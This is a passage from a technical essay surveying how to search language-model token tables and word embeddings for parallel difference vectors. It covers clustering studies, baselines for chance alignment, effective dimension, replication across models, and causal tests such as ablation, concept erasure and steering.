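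The hand check leaves the same question open, because De Vine and colleagues don't define an error or say who did the checking. People are good at finding a link among six related words, and the checkers saw no control frames, such as ones with the bottom row shuffled, to show how readily they accepted a meaningless set. If "error" did include frames that made no sense to the checker, those frames bear on Uno's question. At nine in 1,000, there would be about 190 among the 21,571. De Vine and colleagues put their raw output online, so anyone could separate the mistakes from the frames that are regular but puzzling.

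### Clustering the differences

A more direct approach is to pool all the difference vectors and group them with a standard clustering algorithm. This works well when the vectors all come from related pairs.

Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, clustered the vector differences between the words in 12,458 pairs that belonged to 15 known relations. They scored the clusters with the V-measure, which is 1 when every cluster contains a single relation and every relation sits in a single cluster, and falls towards 0 as the clusters become unrelated to the relations. Word2vec scored about 0.36. Plurals and verb forms made compact clusters, while relations of meaning were scattered. About 90% of the pairs like "accept" and "accepts" landed in one cluster, but pairs of parts and wholes were split by subject, with separate clusters for weapons,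 dwellings and vehicles.

Vylomova and colleagues included collective nouns, such as an "army" of "ants", in their word pairs. The clustering put these in a large mixed cluster with pairs like "antibiotics" and "bacteria". The pairs had little in common except that the second word referred to an animal or other living thing, so the clustering had grouped them by one of the words instead of by the relation between the two.

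A search that collects parallel differences between word vectors will return mostly differences that share a word, unless it corrects for this. Subtracting two other words, x and y, from any word w gives the differences w − x and w − y. If the three vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between these differences is 0.5, because both contain w. If w's vector is twice as long as the others, the cosine is 0.8. Every word is therefore the centre of a star of thousands of differences that are all moderately parallel but have no relation in common. Real relations usually have cosines well below 0.5.

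In *Lexical Relation Mining in Neural Word Embeddings*, Jadhav, Amir and Pardos (2020) clustered word pairs with K-means, a common algorithm that divides points among a fixed number of centres. On 207 pairs from 13 relations, it reached a V-measure of 0.82 with word2vec. They then added the unrelated pairs that a real search would face by including every combination of the words in the set that occurred together in at least one Wikipedia sentence. This gave 369,688 pairs, nearly all of them unrelated, and the V-measure fell to 0.003.

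Much of that collapse comes from the scoring. Jadhav and colleagues gave all the unrelated pairs a single label, "noise", and the V-measure penalizes an algorithm for spreading one label over several clusters. But hundreds of thousands of unrelated differences point in all directions, and no sensible method would group them together. Homogeneity, the half of the score without this penalty, fell from 0.88 to 0.24. That is a poor result, though the clusters still carried about a quarter of the information about which relation a pair belonged to.

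Jadhav and colleagues also estimated the number of clusters from the data, by looking for the number that made the clusters tightest and best separated. Of the values they tried, 1,000 was the best, although the set had only 13 relations. The set contains 905 different words, and stars would produce about one cluster per word, but nobody has checked whether they explain the result.

For a larger search, they used 10,354 words, which have 107,194,962 differences counting both directions. They judged this too many to cluster, so they averaged the known pairs of each of the 13 relations, kept the 2,000 differences closest to each average, and clustered those. This limited the search to 26,000 differences near familiar relations, 0.02% of the total, so it was no longer a search for unknown axes. The results still varied. All the new pairs in the best cluster for gender were correct, including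 "actor" and "actress", but none of those in the cluster for plurals were. The incorrect pairs include "banana", "cake" and "pineapple", each matched with "melons", which looks like a star around "melons".

Unrelated pairs also showed the difference between a gap and a regular step. Vylomova and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize each relation from difference vectors, then tested them on equal numbers of real and random pairs. The past-tense classifier accepted "turn" and "took" as a pair. It had learned that a present-tense verb should come first and a past-tense verb second, but not that both should be forms of the same verb. For parts and wholes, only 13% of the pairs the classifier accepted were right. Retraining it with reversed and shuffled pairs as counterexamples raised that figure to 95%. An unsupervised search has no pairs to shuffle until it has found a relation, so it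 can't train on such counterexamples, but it can compute the PCS for each group it returns.

### Seeding the search with spelling

In *Unsupervised Morphology Induction Using Word Embeddings*, Soricut and Och (2015) avoided most of these problems by using spelling to find candidate pairs. Their program lists every change of prefix or suffix that turns one word in the vocabulary into another. It then adds the offset of one pair to the first word of another pair with the same spelling change, and checks whether the second word is among the 100 words nearest the result. This check succeeds 68.1% of the time for replacing "-ed" with "-ing", but only 1.6% of the time for deleting an initial "S", which turns "Scream" into "cream".

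So an easy but unreliable source of pairs is good enough if the vectors are used to decide which pairs to keep. However, spelling can only be used to find relations that show in the spelling. A rule such as "add -s" also covers both plural nouns and verbs, which have different offsets, so Soricut and Och's program next separates them. It picks the single offset that accounts for the most pairs, removes those pairs, and repeats until the best remaining offset accounts for fewer than ten. Because this step doesn't depend on spelling, any search that produces a mixed set of pairs could use it to split them into axes.

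### What a token table would return first

All four studies used vectors of whole words, and three removed or limited the oddities of raw text. A language model's token table is messier, with separate rows for "walk", "Walk" and "walked", and more rows for versions of some of these with a leading space. Each of these contrasts (capitalization, inflection and a leading space) supplies thousands of ready-made pairs.

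In *Vocab Diet*, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025) counted the variants of English words in the tokenizer of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Of its roughly 100,000 tokens, 24,600 are English words with a leading space. Ignoring capitalization leaves 17,700, and also merging inflected and derived forms leaves 14,300. About 42% of the word tokens are therefore variants of other word tokens.

Reif and colleagues also showed that the variants lie along consistent offsets. They took word pairs from a database of word forms, averaged the vector differences for each type of change, and added the average to the vector of a base word. To test how the model interpreted the sum, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word and checked which word came out. They ran the test with the sum itself and again with the hidden states that the first ten layers computed from it. The table gives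 results for words that have their own token in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Change | Words tested | Right word, from the sum itself | Right word, from an early layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letter | 6,000 | 80% | 89% |
| Plural noun | 800 | 92% | 96% |
| Form that is both plural noun and present-tense verb | 1,600 | 87% | 91% |
| Past tense | 600 | 71% | 81% |
| All derivations (such as "-er" and "un-") | 51 | 31% | 45% |

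The number of words matters as much as the percentages. Capitalization alone accounts for 6,000 pairs, over a hundred times as many as a relation in BATS. A program that ranks its findings by number of pairs will put capitalization at or near the top, followed by inflections.

Other surface properties have directions too. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, a post on the structure of token tables, reports that a simple linear fit recovers the number of characters in a token very cleanly, and that "begins with a space" also has a strong direction. By comparison, the average offset from country to capital explained 18.58% of the variance for countries left out of the average, against 0.25% for a random vector. This result may reflect only the general difference between countries and capitals. The post adds that relations between words are hard to search for in a token table because most interesting names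 span several tokens and so have no row of their own.

Word frequency is another candidate. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) tracks the token embeddings of two models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, through training and finds that they come to reflect meaning, syntax and frequency. The match with these known properties peaks about 15% of the way through, but the vectors keep changing rapidly afterwards. The later changes could reflect structure nobody has labelled, or they could be drift that makes no difference to the model.

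Methods that look for single directions instead of word pairs find the same surface properties first. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) examined the leading directions in three models' vocabularies. The most coherent of these picked out punctuation in GPT-OSS-120B, old English spellings in Gemma-2-2B and Korean script in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### The closest attempt on a large language model

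No published study appears to have searched the token table of a large language model for parallel differences without seed words. Reif and colleagues took their pairs from a database and mention unsupervised discovery of word structure as future work.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) came nearest to such a search in *The Geometry of Concepts*. They used sparse autoencoders trained on the hidden states of Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google. An autoencoder's learned directions often correspond to concepts, so they looked for parallelograms among the directions. They computed the differences between all pairs of directions and clustered them with K-means. They reported that the search "found mostly noise".

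To find out why, Li and colleagues examined word pairs with known relations in an early layer of the model. Even there, the pairs formed poor parallelograms. Word length accounted for the most variation among the differences between paired words. For example, "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" and "Bern", so Austria → Vienna and Switzerland → Bern point in different directions even if the model represents the relation consistently. They call such properties distractors and removed them with linear discriminant analysis, which takes points with known group labels and keeps the directions that best separate the groups. The pairs then formed clean clusters, one for each relation.

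The method needs to know in advance which pairs belong together, so the clean clusters aren't the result of a search. It keeps whatever distinguishes the relations on the list and discards the rest. Li and colleagues mention in passing that some of the distractors had no clear linguistic meaning. These were noise for their purpose, but Uno wanted to find this sort of direction, one that dominates the differences between words and that nobody can name. Li and colleagues did not test whether the model uses them.

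### How the search could run today

The failures so far suggest that a better search would begin by cleaning the vocabulary. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for concepts among a model's tokens without using pairs, has to filter out reserved and untrained tokens, which "cluster tightly because they are untrained". Such tokens would do even more damage in a search for pairs, because if a thousand of them sit at nearly the same point, every ordinary token has a thousand nearly identical differences to them.

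Next, the program has to choose which differences to keep, because a table of 100,000 tokens has 5 billion. An obvious way to reduce the number is to draw a random 1%. That would keep about 60 of the 6,000 capital-letter pairs, which is plenty, and 10,000 of the million differences across a gap between two groups of 1,000 tokens. But it would usually keep one or none of the pairs in a relation that has only 50. Random sampling therefore finds gaps and surface forms but misses small regular differences. Sampling only among near neighbours, as De Vine and colleagues did, would keep those small differences but bring back the bias towards pairs that people already find related. A thorough search would have to use both kinds of sampling.

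The usual way to find parallel differences in the sample is approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds most of a vector's closest matches without comparing it with every other vector. One version draws 20 random planes through the origin and puts two vectors in the same bucket if they fall on the same side of every plane. Two differences with a cosine of 0.9 share a bucket about 4.5% of the time, so repeating the draw a few dozen times will usually put them in the same bucket at least once. Two with a cosine of 0.3 share a bucket about 0.003% of the time, so it would take about 30,000 repetitions.

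Real axes have a low OCS. In GPT-2's token table, even the derivations average only 0.27. The differences that make up an axis are usually not each other's closest matches. They lie closer to their common average than to each other, with a cosine to that average of about 0.55 for a large group whose OCS is 0.3. The program should therefore gather a few similar differences, average them, use the average to gather more, and repeat. It should also let each token appear only once in a group, which eliminates the stars.

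Differences in surface form need to be removed before the search, or the averages will tend to reflect them. One option is to subtract from every vector its component along the known offsets for capitals, leading spaces, inflections and length. But capital letters correlate with names, and frequency correlates with almost everything, so this would also remove part of any axis correlated with them. The transformation that Feucht and colleagues built from attention heads that copy meaning has a similar drawback, since it keeps only what those heads extract.

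The other option is to keep only one form of each word. For GPT-4's tokenizer, that leaves 14,300 base forms and about 102 million pairs, few enough to compare every pair with every other. One could compress each pair's difference vector to 256 numbers by random projection, which changes a typical cosine by about 0.06, and recheck the best matches with the full vectors. The comparison would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, or a few hours on a single data-centre graphics processor that performs several hundred trillion a second. Nobody has done this search, although the amount of computation is no longer an obstacle. In 2020, Jadhav and colleagues set aside a collection of about this size as too large to cluster.

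This version leaves out three quarters of the table, including word pieces, computer code and most other languages. The omitted entries may well be the better place to look for axes that people cannot read, because people have named the contrasts between whole English words for centuries but hardly anyone has had a reason to name a contrast between word fragments.

Even a complete search would miss relations that a model stores in another form. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, compared words for states of water, such as "icy water" and "boiling water", with temperatures in degrees Celsius. In a hidden layer of Gemma-2-2b, the step from icy to boiling water and the step from 1 °C to 100 °C were almost perpendicular, as were other matching steps, with an average cosine of 0.07. Yet the two sets had similar shapes. If two steps pointed in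 similar directions among the water words, the matching steps tended to do so among the temperatures. The rank correlation between the two patterns was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when Cowley and colleagues shuffled the labels. (Shuffling doesn't bring it to zero because steps that share a word resemble each other in any arrangement.)

A search for parallel differences would not have found the connection between water and temperature. Cowley and colleagues found it because they knew which temperature to match with which word. Trying every possible matching would have taken more computation than they had available, so searching for this kind of structure without human hints is not yet feasible.

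## Ruling out chance

A search for parallel differences always returns some group of pairs. To pass the second of the four tests, a group must be more parallel than the best one the same search would find in vectors with no structure. This threshold depends on the number of comparisons and, above all, on how many dimensions the vectors actually vary in.

### How parallel noise can be

A rough estimate takes only a few lines. Suppose each of 50,000 tokens has a random vector, independent of the others and spread equally over d dimensions. There are then about 1.25 billion difference vectors and 7.8 × 10¹⁷ ways to compare two of them. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, and large cosines are extremely rare:

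P(cosine > t) ≤ exp(−d·t²/2)

Multiplying this by the number of comparisons, N, gives a ceiling on how many of them should exceed t. The largest cosine that luck is likely to produce is roughly the value of t at which the ceiling falls to 1:

t = √(2 ln N / d)

Here ln N is about 41.2. For d = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2, t is √(82.4/768), or about 0.33. For the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2, it is 0.14. At 768 dimensions, chance alone would also give roughly 9 billion comparisons a cosine above 0.2, so a list of the best few hundred could look quite convincing.

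The formula fails when d is small. For 50 dimensions it gives 1.28, which is impossible for a cosine. A sharper version replaces exp(−d·t²/2) with (1 − t²)^((d−1)/2), which equals 1/N at t = 0.90. In 50 dimensions, then, luck alone would produce two unrelated differences only 26 degrees apart. (*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) studies such extreme angles in general, both for a fixed dimension and for one that grows with the number of vectors.)

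An axis needs many parallel pairs, and large groups are harder to find by luck. The probability that k random differences have an OCS of ρ or more is roughly

[(1 − ρ)^(k−1) · (1 + (k − 1)ρ)]^(d/2)

which for k = 2 is almost the same as the sharper version above. There are about 10⁴⁰⁵ ways to choose 50 pairs and the order of the words in each. Setting the expected number of groups to 1 again gives the last column of the table.

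| Dimensions | Largest cosine between two differences | Highest OCS for a group of 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 768 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.90 | about 0.55 |

No practical search would find the very best group, so these figures are upper limits. Fournier and colleagues measured an average OCS of 0.071 for encyclopedic relations in GPT-2 and 0.097 for inflections. A thorough search of 768-dimensional noise could still find groups about as parallel as those relations. In 50-dimensional noise, it could find groups far more parallel than a typical real relation.

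The problem comes entirely from searching. If someone fixes a list of k pairs before looking at the vectors, its OCS in noise is zero on average, with a standard deviation of √(2/(k(k − 1)d)) in d dimensions. For 50 pairs in 768 dimensions, that is about 0.001, so an OCS of 0.071 is about 70 standard deviations above zero. This is overwhelming evidence for a list that a person wrote in advance, but the same score can be no evidence at all if a program found the list by searching the vectors.

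### Shared words and near-duplicates

Real vocabularies differ from this noise in ways that make false alarms more common. One is that two differences can share a token. Among 50,000 tokens, about 62 trillion pairs of differences do. That is only one pair in 12,500, but their cosines are about 0.5, while chance otherwise produces cosines only up to 0.33 at 768 dimensions. These pairs would therefore fill the top of the list unless each token may appear only once in a group.

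That rule fails when the vocabulary contains near-duplicate tokens. A vocabulary may contain "walk" and "teapot" in four versions each, with and without a capital letter and a leading space. Matching each version of "walk" to the same version of "teapot" gives four pairs that share no token, but their differences are nearly identical, so one accidental difference is counted four times. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, found a more extreme case in the embedding table of GLM-4.7, a 358-billion-parameter model, where 485 rows are close to zero and all point in one direction. A program should merge such tokens before it counts anything.

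### The effective dimension

Real vectors differ from simple noise mainly because they concentrate in a few directions. The formulas should therefore use the effective dimension, but the several ways to define it give very different answers.

For chance cosines, the most relevant definition is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the vectors along their principal directions (the perpendicular directions that capture the most spread), then

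PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

As *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes, the participation ratio (PR) is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and d if the variance is equal in all d directions. It matters here because the average squared cosine between two random vectors with these variances is approximately 1/PR, just as it is 1/d for evenly spread vectors. Taking differences cancels any mean that all the tokens share but doesn't change the participation ratio.

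A single dominant direction is enough to make the participation ratio low. If one direction out of 768 holds half the variance and the others share the rest equally, the ratio is about 4. Even that figure can understate the risk of chance alignment, because the most parallel differences will be those that happen to lie along the dominant direction.

Published studies mostly measure other quantities. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models and computed the effective rank of each unembedding matrix, which is the exponential of the entropy of its singular values. It ranged from about 10% to 80% of the model's width. It rose with larger training batches and fell with lower weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small. Models with almost the same prediction error had very different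 effective ranks, so the chance level for one model can't be used for another. Effective rank is also far less sensitive to dominant directions than the participation ratio is, and would be about 708 in the example where the participation ratio is 4.

A theoretical argument suggests the participation ratio could be much lower than the width. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) predicts that the variances should fall off as a power of their rank, because token frequencies do. If the k-th largest variance were proportional to 1/k, a 4,096-dimensional table would have a participation ratio of about 48, and a steeper fall would lower it further. This is a plausible low estimate rather than a measurement, because the derivation relates the variances to token frequency, whereas a search counts each token once.

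The most widely quoted figures are lower still, but they come from nearest-neighbour methods, which measure a different kind of dimension, based on how quickly distances grow from a point's closest neighbour to its next closest. Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025), in *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, applied one to the Pythia models and got values from 25 to 122, with the highest in the largest model. Quemy showed that the growth with model size was an artefact of tokens with unusually short vectors. Two unrelated vectors of length 1 lie about 1.41 apart, but a vector close to zero lies only about 1 away from both. The short vectors therefore become the nearest neighbours of nearly every token, all at almost the same distance, which raises the estimated dimension. After removing the shortest tenth of the vectors, Quemy got about 10 to 17 for every size of Pythia, and between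 9.5 and 20 for ten of eleven embedding tables, from GPT-2 to the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3. The exception was Qwen 3.8-27B, which fell from 754 to 74.

The nearest-neighbour estimate of 15 dimensions is the wrong number to use in the chance formula, because cosines depend on how many dimensions the embeddings spread across. A coiled wire, for example, is one-dimensional by a nearest-neighbour measure but spreads across three dimensions. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) counted the principal directions needed to cover 95% of the variance among the 1,200 nearest neighbours of individual tokens in GPT-2 medium, whose embeddings have 1,024 dimensions. The counts in their examples ran from 508 to 635, close to the 605 they got around random points.

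However, a narrow set of vectors can vary in far fewer dimensions than the space that contains it. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) reports that when a model rewrites one text thousands of times, the differences between the original's embedding and those of the new versions have an estimated dimension of only 4 to 32, in a 768-dimensional space. These embeddings represent whole texts, but a search confined to one subject or one kind of token may face the same problem.

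Anyone with a model's weights can compute the participation ratio of its token table in seconds, and a search should start there. A low ratio is a good reason to whiten the table, which means rescaling it so that the spread is equal in all directions. Whitening raises the participation ratio to the table's full width, so in a 4,096-dimensional table the largest cosine expected by chance could fall from around 0.9 to around 0.14. This benefit doesn't depend on whether the results are readable. However, whitening also shrinks any real axis that lies along a dominant direction.

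### Running the search on noise

Formulas cover only tidy noise. A safer method is to put artificial data through the whole search and see what comes out. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, worked out a version of this for comparing two neural networks. They score how similarly the networks represent the same items, then shuffle which item in one network goes with which in the other, and score them again K times. The p-value is

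p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks then look more alike because there are more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the whole selection for every shuffle and compare the best real match with the best shuffled ones. Correcting each comparison separately and then picking the best still inflated the result. The same test for word pairs would run the full search on, say, 99 artificial token tables. If the real table's best group scores higher than the best group in every artificial table, p is 0.01.

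The artificial tables have to keep whatever makes false alarms likely. Random vectors with the same covariance as the real ones keep the crowding but not the near-duplicates, so the program should merge those first. This control is strict because a real axis with thousands of pairs, such as capitalization, adds to the covariance and makes the noise more parallel too.

Reshuffling the partners within a group, as the PCS does, is a slightly different test. It mainly checks whether true partners are closer to each other than to the other words. The difference vectors have the same sum however the words are paired, so reshuffling lowers the cosines between them mainly by making the vectors longer. In high-dimensional noise, the partners a search picks are hardly closer than any others, so a group that is parallel by luck gets a PCS near 0.5, as would two sets of words separated by a gap. A PCS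 well above 0.5 is therefore decent evidence against luck, with two exceptions. With an effective dimension of around 50, the most parallel pairs in noise are also noticeably closer together, which raises the PCS. A search restricted to near neighbours, like that of De Vine and colleagues, has the same effect because it only picks close partners.

An untrained model is a useful control for hidden states. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models using CKA, a similarity score that is 1 when two models arrange the same inputs identically up to rotation and scale. Pairs of trained models averaged 0.612, while randomly initialised versions averaged 0.864, so much of what looks like learned structure can come from the architecture. This control adds little for the token table, since an untrained table is usually random numbers.

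The most direct check is to test a direction on held-out pairs. The program divides the vocabulary at random before searching, searches one half, fixes the direction it finds, and counts how many differences in the other half lie close to it. Splitting a finished list in half doesn't work, because the program chose both halves for being parallel. If a relation has 200 pairs, about 50 will have both words in the first half of the vocabulary, about 50 will have both in the second, and the rest will have one word in each. At 768 effective dimensions, about 7 of the 312 million differences in the second half would have a cosine above 0.2 with the fixed direction by luck, in one order or the other, so 50 more would stand out clearly. At 50 effective dimensions, about 9,000 would pass even a threshold of 0.55 by luck, too many for the 50 real pairs to be noticeable.

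### Nonsense categories with the same geometry

A version of this problem has come up in published work on concepts in language models. Park's group followed up its work on Llama 2 by reporting two regularities in the whitened unembedding matrix of Gemma-2B, a small Google model. The direction for a broad concept such as "animal" is perpendicular to the step from it to a narrower concept it contains, such as "mammal". Categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a triangle or its counterpart in more dimensions.

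*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports results from running the same code on other words, including a set of nonsense categories. One of these categories contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The nonsense categories were perpendicular in the same way and also formed polytopes. The animal categories gave the same results with a random unembedding matrix in place of the trained one.

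Both results follow from high dimension and whitening. Whitening makes the vocabulary vectors as perpendicular to each other as possible. If there were as many dimensions as tokens, it could make them exactly perpendicular, and the reported relations would hold for any categories. Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, but random directions in its embedding space are still nearly perpendicular, with cosines of around 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Polytopes also arise easily by chance, because a random point in a high-dimensional space almost never falls inside the shape that a few other points span.

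The critics also found that words for joy were nearly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, and argued that opposites should point in opposite directions. This is weaker evidence than the nonsense words and the random matrix, because it relies on an intuition about how a model ought to represent emotions. A reader of the post also pointed out that the original plot of animals showed the same words that had been used to compute its axes. Mammals would therefore have landed in the "mammal" region whatever the model had learned.

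Park's group does not appear to have published a reply. The objection seems right about perpendicularity and polytopes, but it does not undermine the earlier result about parallel differences in Llama 2. That test used held-out pairs, and whitened noise would have failed it because random directions in high dimensions tend to be perpendicular rather than parallel.

### Scoring the same pairs in another model

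Coordinates mean nothing outside the model they come from. The 300th number in a Llama vector has no counterpart in a GPT-2 vector, and the two vectors may not even have the same length. A list of word pairs has no such problem. Anyone can look up the same tokens in a second model, subtract, and compute the OCS and PCS there, provided that both vocabularies contain the words. (The directions that a sparse autoencoder learns are harder to compare, since they can change from one training run to the next.)

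Testing the same list of pairs in a second model is probably the best available control. The search had no access to that model, so the list is fixed in advance and its score there needs no correction for the search. Even with an effective dimension of 50, the OCS of 50 unrelated pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.004, so a score of 0.03 in the second model would be about seven standard deviations above zero.

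Finding the same axis in a second model rules out chance, but the axis may still only track word length, frequency or capitalization, which would replicate too. The second model has to be reasonably independent of the first. Lee, Weber and colleagues found that the token embeddings of Llama 3 models barely change when Meta trains them further to follow instructions, so agreement between the versions before and after that training is almost no evidence against chance.

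Whether a real axis should replicate depends on how much geometry models share. Lee, Weber and colleagues computed the cosines between 20,000 random tokens in each of several models and correlated them across models. The correlations were high within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families and lower within Gemma 2. In the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, only the cosines from the unembedding matrices correlated well. A list found in the embedding matrix of such a model could therefore fail to replicate even within its own family.

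The overlap is smaller across model families. *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (2023) compared each token's 100 nearest neighbours in different multilingual models. Two sizes of XLM-R shared about 60 neighbours on average, while the smallest BLOOM model shared 5 to 10 with models from other families. Two random sets of 100 from the 45,000 tokens the models have in common would share about 0.2 on average.

The Platonic representation hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024) holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a common one, even between models of text and models of images. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence for a version limited to text. Its method, vec2vec, learns to translate sentence embeddings from one model's space into another's without training on any text embedded by both models. In most of the paper's tests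 on questions and answers from the web, over 90% of the translated vectors were closer to the right target than to any of about 8,000 others. On medical records, which differ from the training text, the figure varied from 1% to 100% depending on the pair of models.

The vec2vec experiments also show that a high cosine can be misleading. For one pair of models, a simpler method produced vectors with an average cosine of 0.85 to their targets but almost never picked the right target. Vec2vec's average was only slightly higher, at 0.87, but it picked the right target 95% of the time.

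Later tests have narrowed the hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues applied their shuffling control to 204 pairs of language and vision models. This correction reduced the correlation between overall similarity (measured by CKA) and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The models still matched on which items were near neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, objected that even the neighbour result came from a set of only 1,024 items, where the "nearest" item may not be very near. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours shared by a text model and an image model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of that drop to the method, since an item's ten nearest neighbours lie much closer to it in a larger set.

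Most of this dispute concerns text and images. For axes between words, the relevant comparison is between language models, where the evidence is better. In the experiments of Koepke and colleagues, pairs of models of the same kind, including pairs of language models, still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the large sets. Six language models from different families also ranked the distances between similar image captions in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. These are embeddings of whole captions, and agreement about distances doesn't guarantee that the same word pairs will have parallel differences, but it makes replication reasonable to expect.

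If a list fails in every other model, chance is the most likely explanation, though the first model could have learned an axis that the others did not. Training the same model again from a different random start would help distinguish these explanations, since only an axis that comes from the architecture and training text should reappear. Retraining is affordable for a small model but hardly for a large one.

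## Testing whether the model uses a direction

An axis that survives the controls for chance is a real regularity in the vectors, but the model may not use it. This can happen when changes along the direction have no effect on later layers. For example, each layer of GPT-2 small contains a block called an MLP, which expands a hidden state to 3,072 numbers, processes each number separately and then multiplies the result by a matrix that brings it back to 768. This matrix sends at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that information in those dimensions cannot reach the MLP's output, even if a probe can easily detect it.

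*Amnesic Probing* (2020) similarly found that a probe could recover a grammatical property very accurately from the hidden states of BERT, a 2018 language model, even if BERT made little use of that property to predict words. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the hidden states along it and see how the output changes.

### Removing a direction

Multiplying the embedding matrix E by (I − r rᵀ), where I is the identity matrix, removes the direction of the unit vector r. Each token's vector e becomes e − (e·r)r, which sets its coordinate along r to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to r unchanged. Setting the coordinate to its average over the vocabulary is usually better, because zero may be a value that no real token has. The experimenter then runs the model on ordinary text and measures how much the probability of the actual next tokens falls.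 In models that use the same table for input and output, such as GPT-2, the experimenter should edit only the input copy, because editing the output copy changes the token scores directly.

Removing any direction does some damage, and the damage tends to grow with how much the token vectors vary along it. Removing a unit direction r changes a token's vector by an average squared amount of rᵀΣr, which is the variance along r, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. A random direction in d dimensions accounts for 1/d of the total variance on average, while the difference between two random words' vectors accounts for about 1/PR of it, where PR is the participation ratio. With 4,096 dimensions and a participation ratio of 48, that is 85 times as much, so even the difference between two unrelated words, such as teapot − Tuesday, would look important compared with random unit vectors.

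A fair control direction has to carry as much variance as r. One can average the differences between random word pairs, repeat this many times, and keep the resulting directions that carry about as much variance as r. If none carries enough, one can remove several together so that their combined variance matches r's.

A large effect compared with these controls is good evidence that the model uses the direction. A small effect is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere or, as Makelov and colleagues note, normally inactive components may take over when an earlier part of the model changes.

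### Erasing the difference between two groups

After r is removed, the model may still be able to tell the two groups of words apart from other coordinates. Concept erasure edits the vectors until no linear classifier can do better than guessing at separating the groups. *Amnesic Probing* erased properties such as part of speech from BERT's hidden states and measured how BERT's word predictions changed.

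*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that does this with the smallest possible average squared change to the vectors. For two groups it comes to

x′ = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors and c is the difference between the means of the two groups. Each vector moves along c by an amount that depends on how strongly it resembles one group or the other, and the two groups end up with the same mean. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that some information about group membership can survive, since a linear score may still rank members of one group above members of the other, and a non-linear classifier may distinguish the groups even better.

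LEACE needs a label for each word, but the label doesn't have to mean anything. A list of word pairs supplies the labels, because the first words form one group and the second words the other. A simpler version works for words whose labels are known. On a list of pairs, it moves every first word forward by half the average offset and every second word back by the same amount.

Erasure also removes other properties that correlate with the groups. If one group's words are more often capitalized, part of the damage may come from losing capitalization. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) discusses a variant called SPLINCE, which erases one property while preserving the vectors' covariance with another chosen property. The basic control is to erase the difference between random groups of words, again choosing groups whose erasure removes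 the same amount of variance.

### Swapping and steering

Swapping replaces a hidden state's coordinate along r with the coordinate from a different input. If the model's hidden states on inputs A and B are h_A and h_B, the new state is

h_B + (h_A·r − h_B·r) r

The model then continues its run on B, and the experimenter checks whether the output moves towards what A would have produced. Swapping has an advantage over setting the coordinate to zero, because the coordinate always takes a value that occurs on real text. Two useful controls are swapping along other directions of equal variance and swapping along r between inputs that don't differ in the relevant way. Both should have less effect.

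Steering adds a multiple of r to the hidden state, as Park and colleagues did to turn "king" into "queen". The experimenter measures how the output changes as the multiple grows, and compares this with the effect of adding random vectors of the same length, ideally ones along which hidden states vary as much as they do along r. Steering is the easiest of these tests to run, but its results are also the easiest to over-interpret, because a large enough multiple pushes the hidden state to values that no text would produce.

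### A partner test that needs no label

Word pairs allow another test. If the model uses an axis, shifting a word along it should make the model treat that word like the other word in its pair. The test doesn't require anyone to know what the paired words have in common. No published study appears to have run the full test, so the following is a proposed design.

Suppose a search returns 100 pairs such as "cat" and "cats" or "road" and "roads", and pretend that nobody recognizes plurals.

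1. Average the offsets of 50 pairs to get a shift d, and set the other 50 pairs aside.
2. For a held-out pair, collect ordinary sentences that contain "cat". Record the model's probabilities for the words that follow it.
3. Put "cats" in its place, change nothing else, and record them again.
4. Restore "cat", add d to its vector in the input table, and record them a third time.

Call the three sets of probabilities P(cat), P(cats) and P(shifted). The score is the fraction of the distance that the shift covers:

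S = 1 − KL(P(cats) ‖ P(shifted)) / KL(P(cats) ‖ P(cat))

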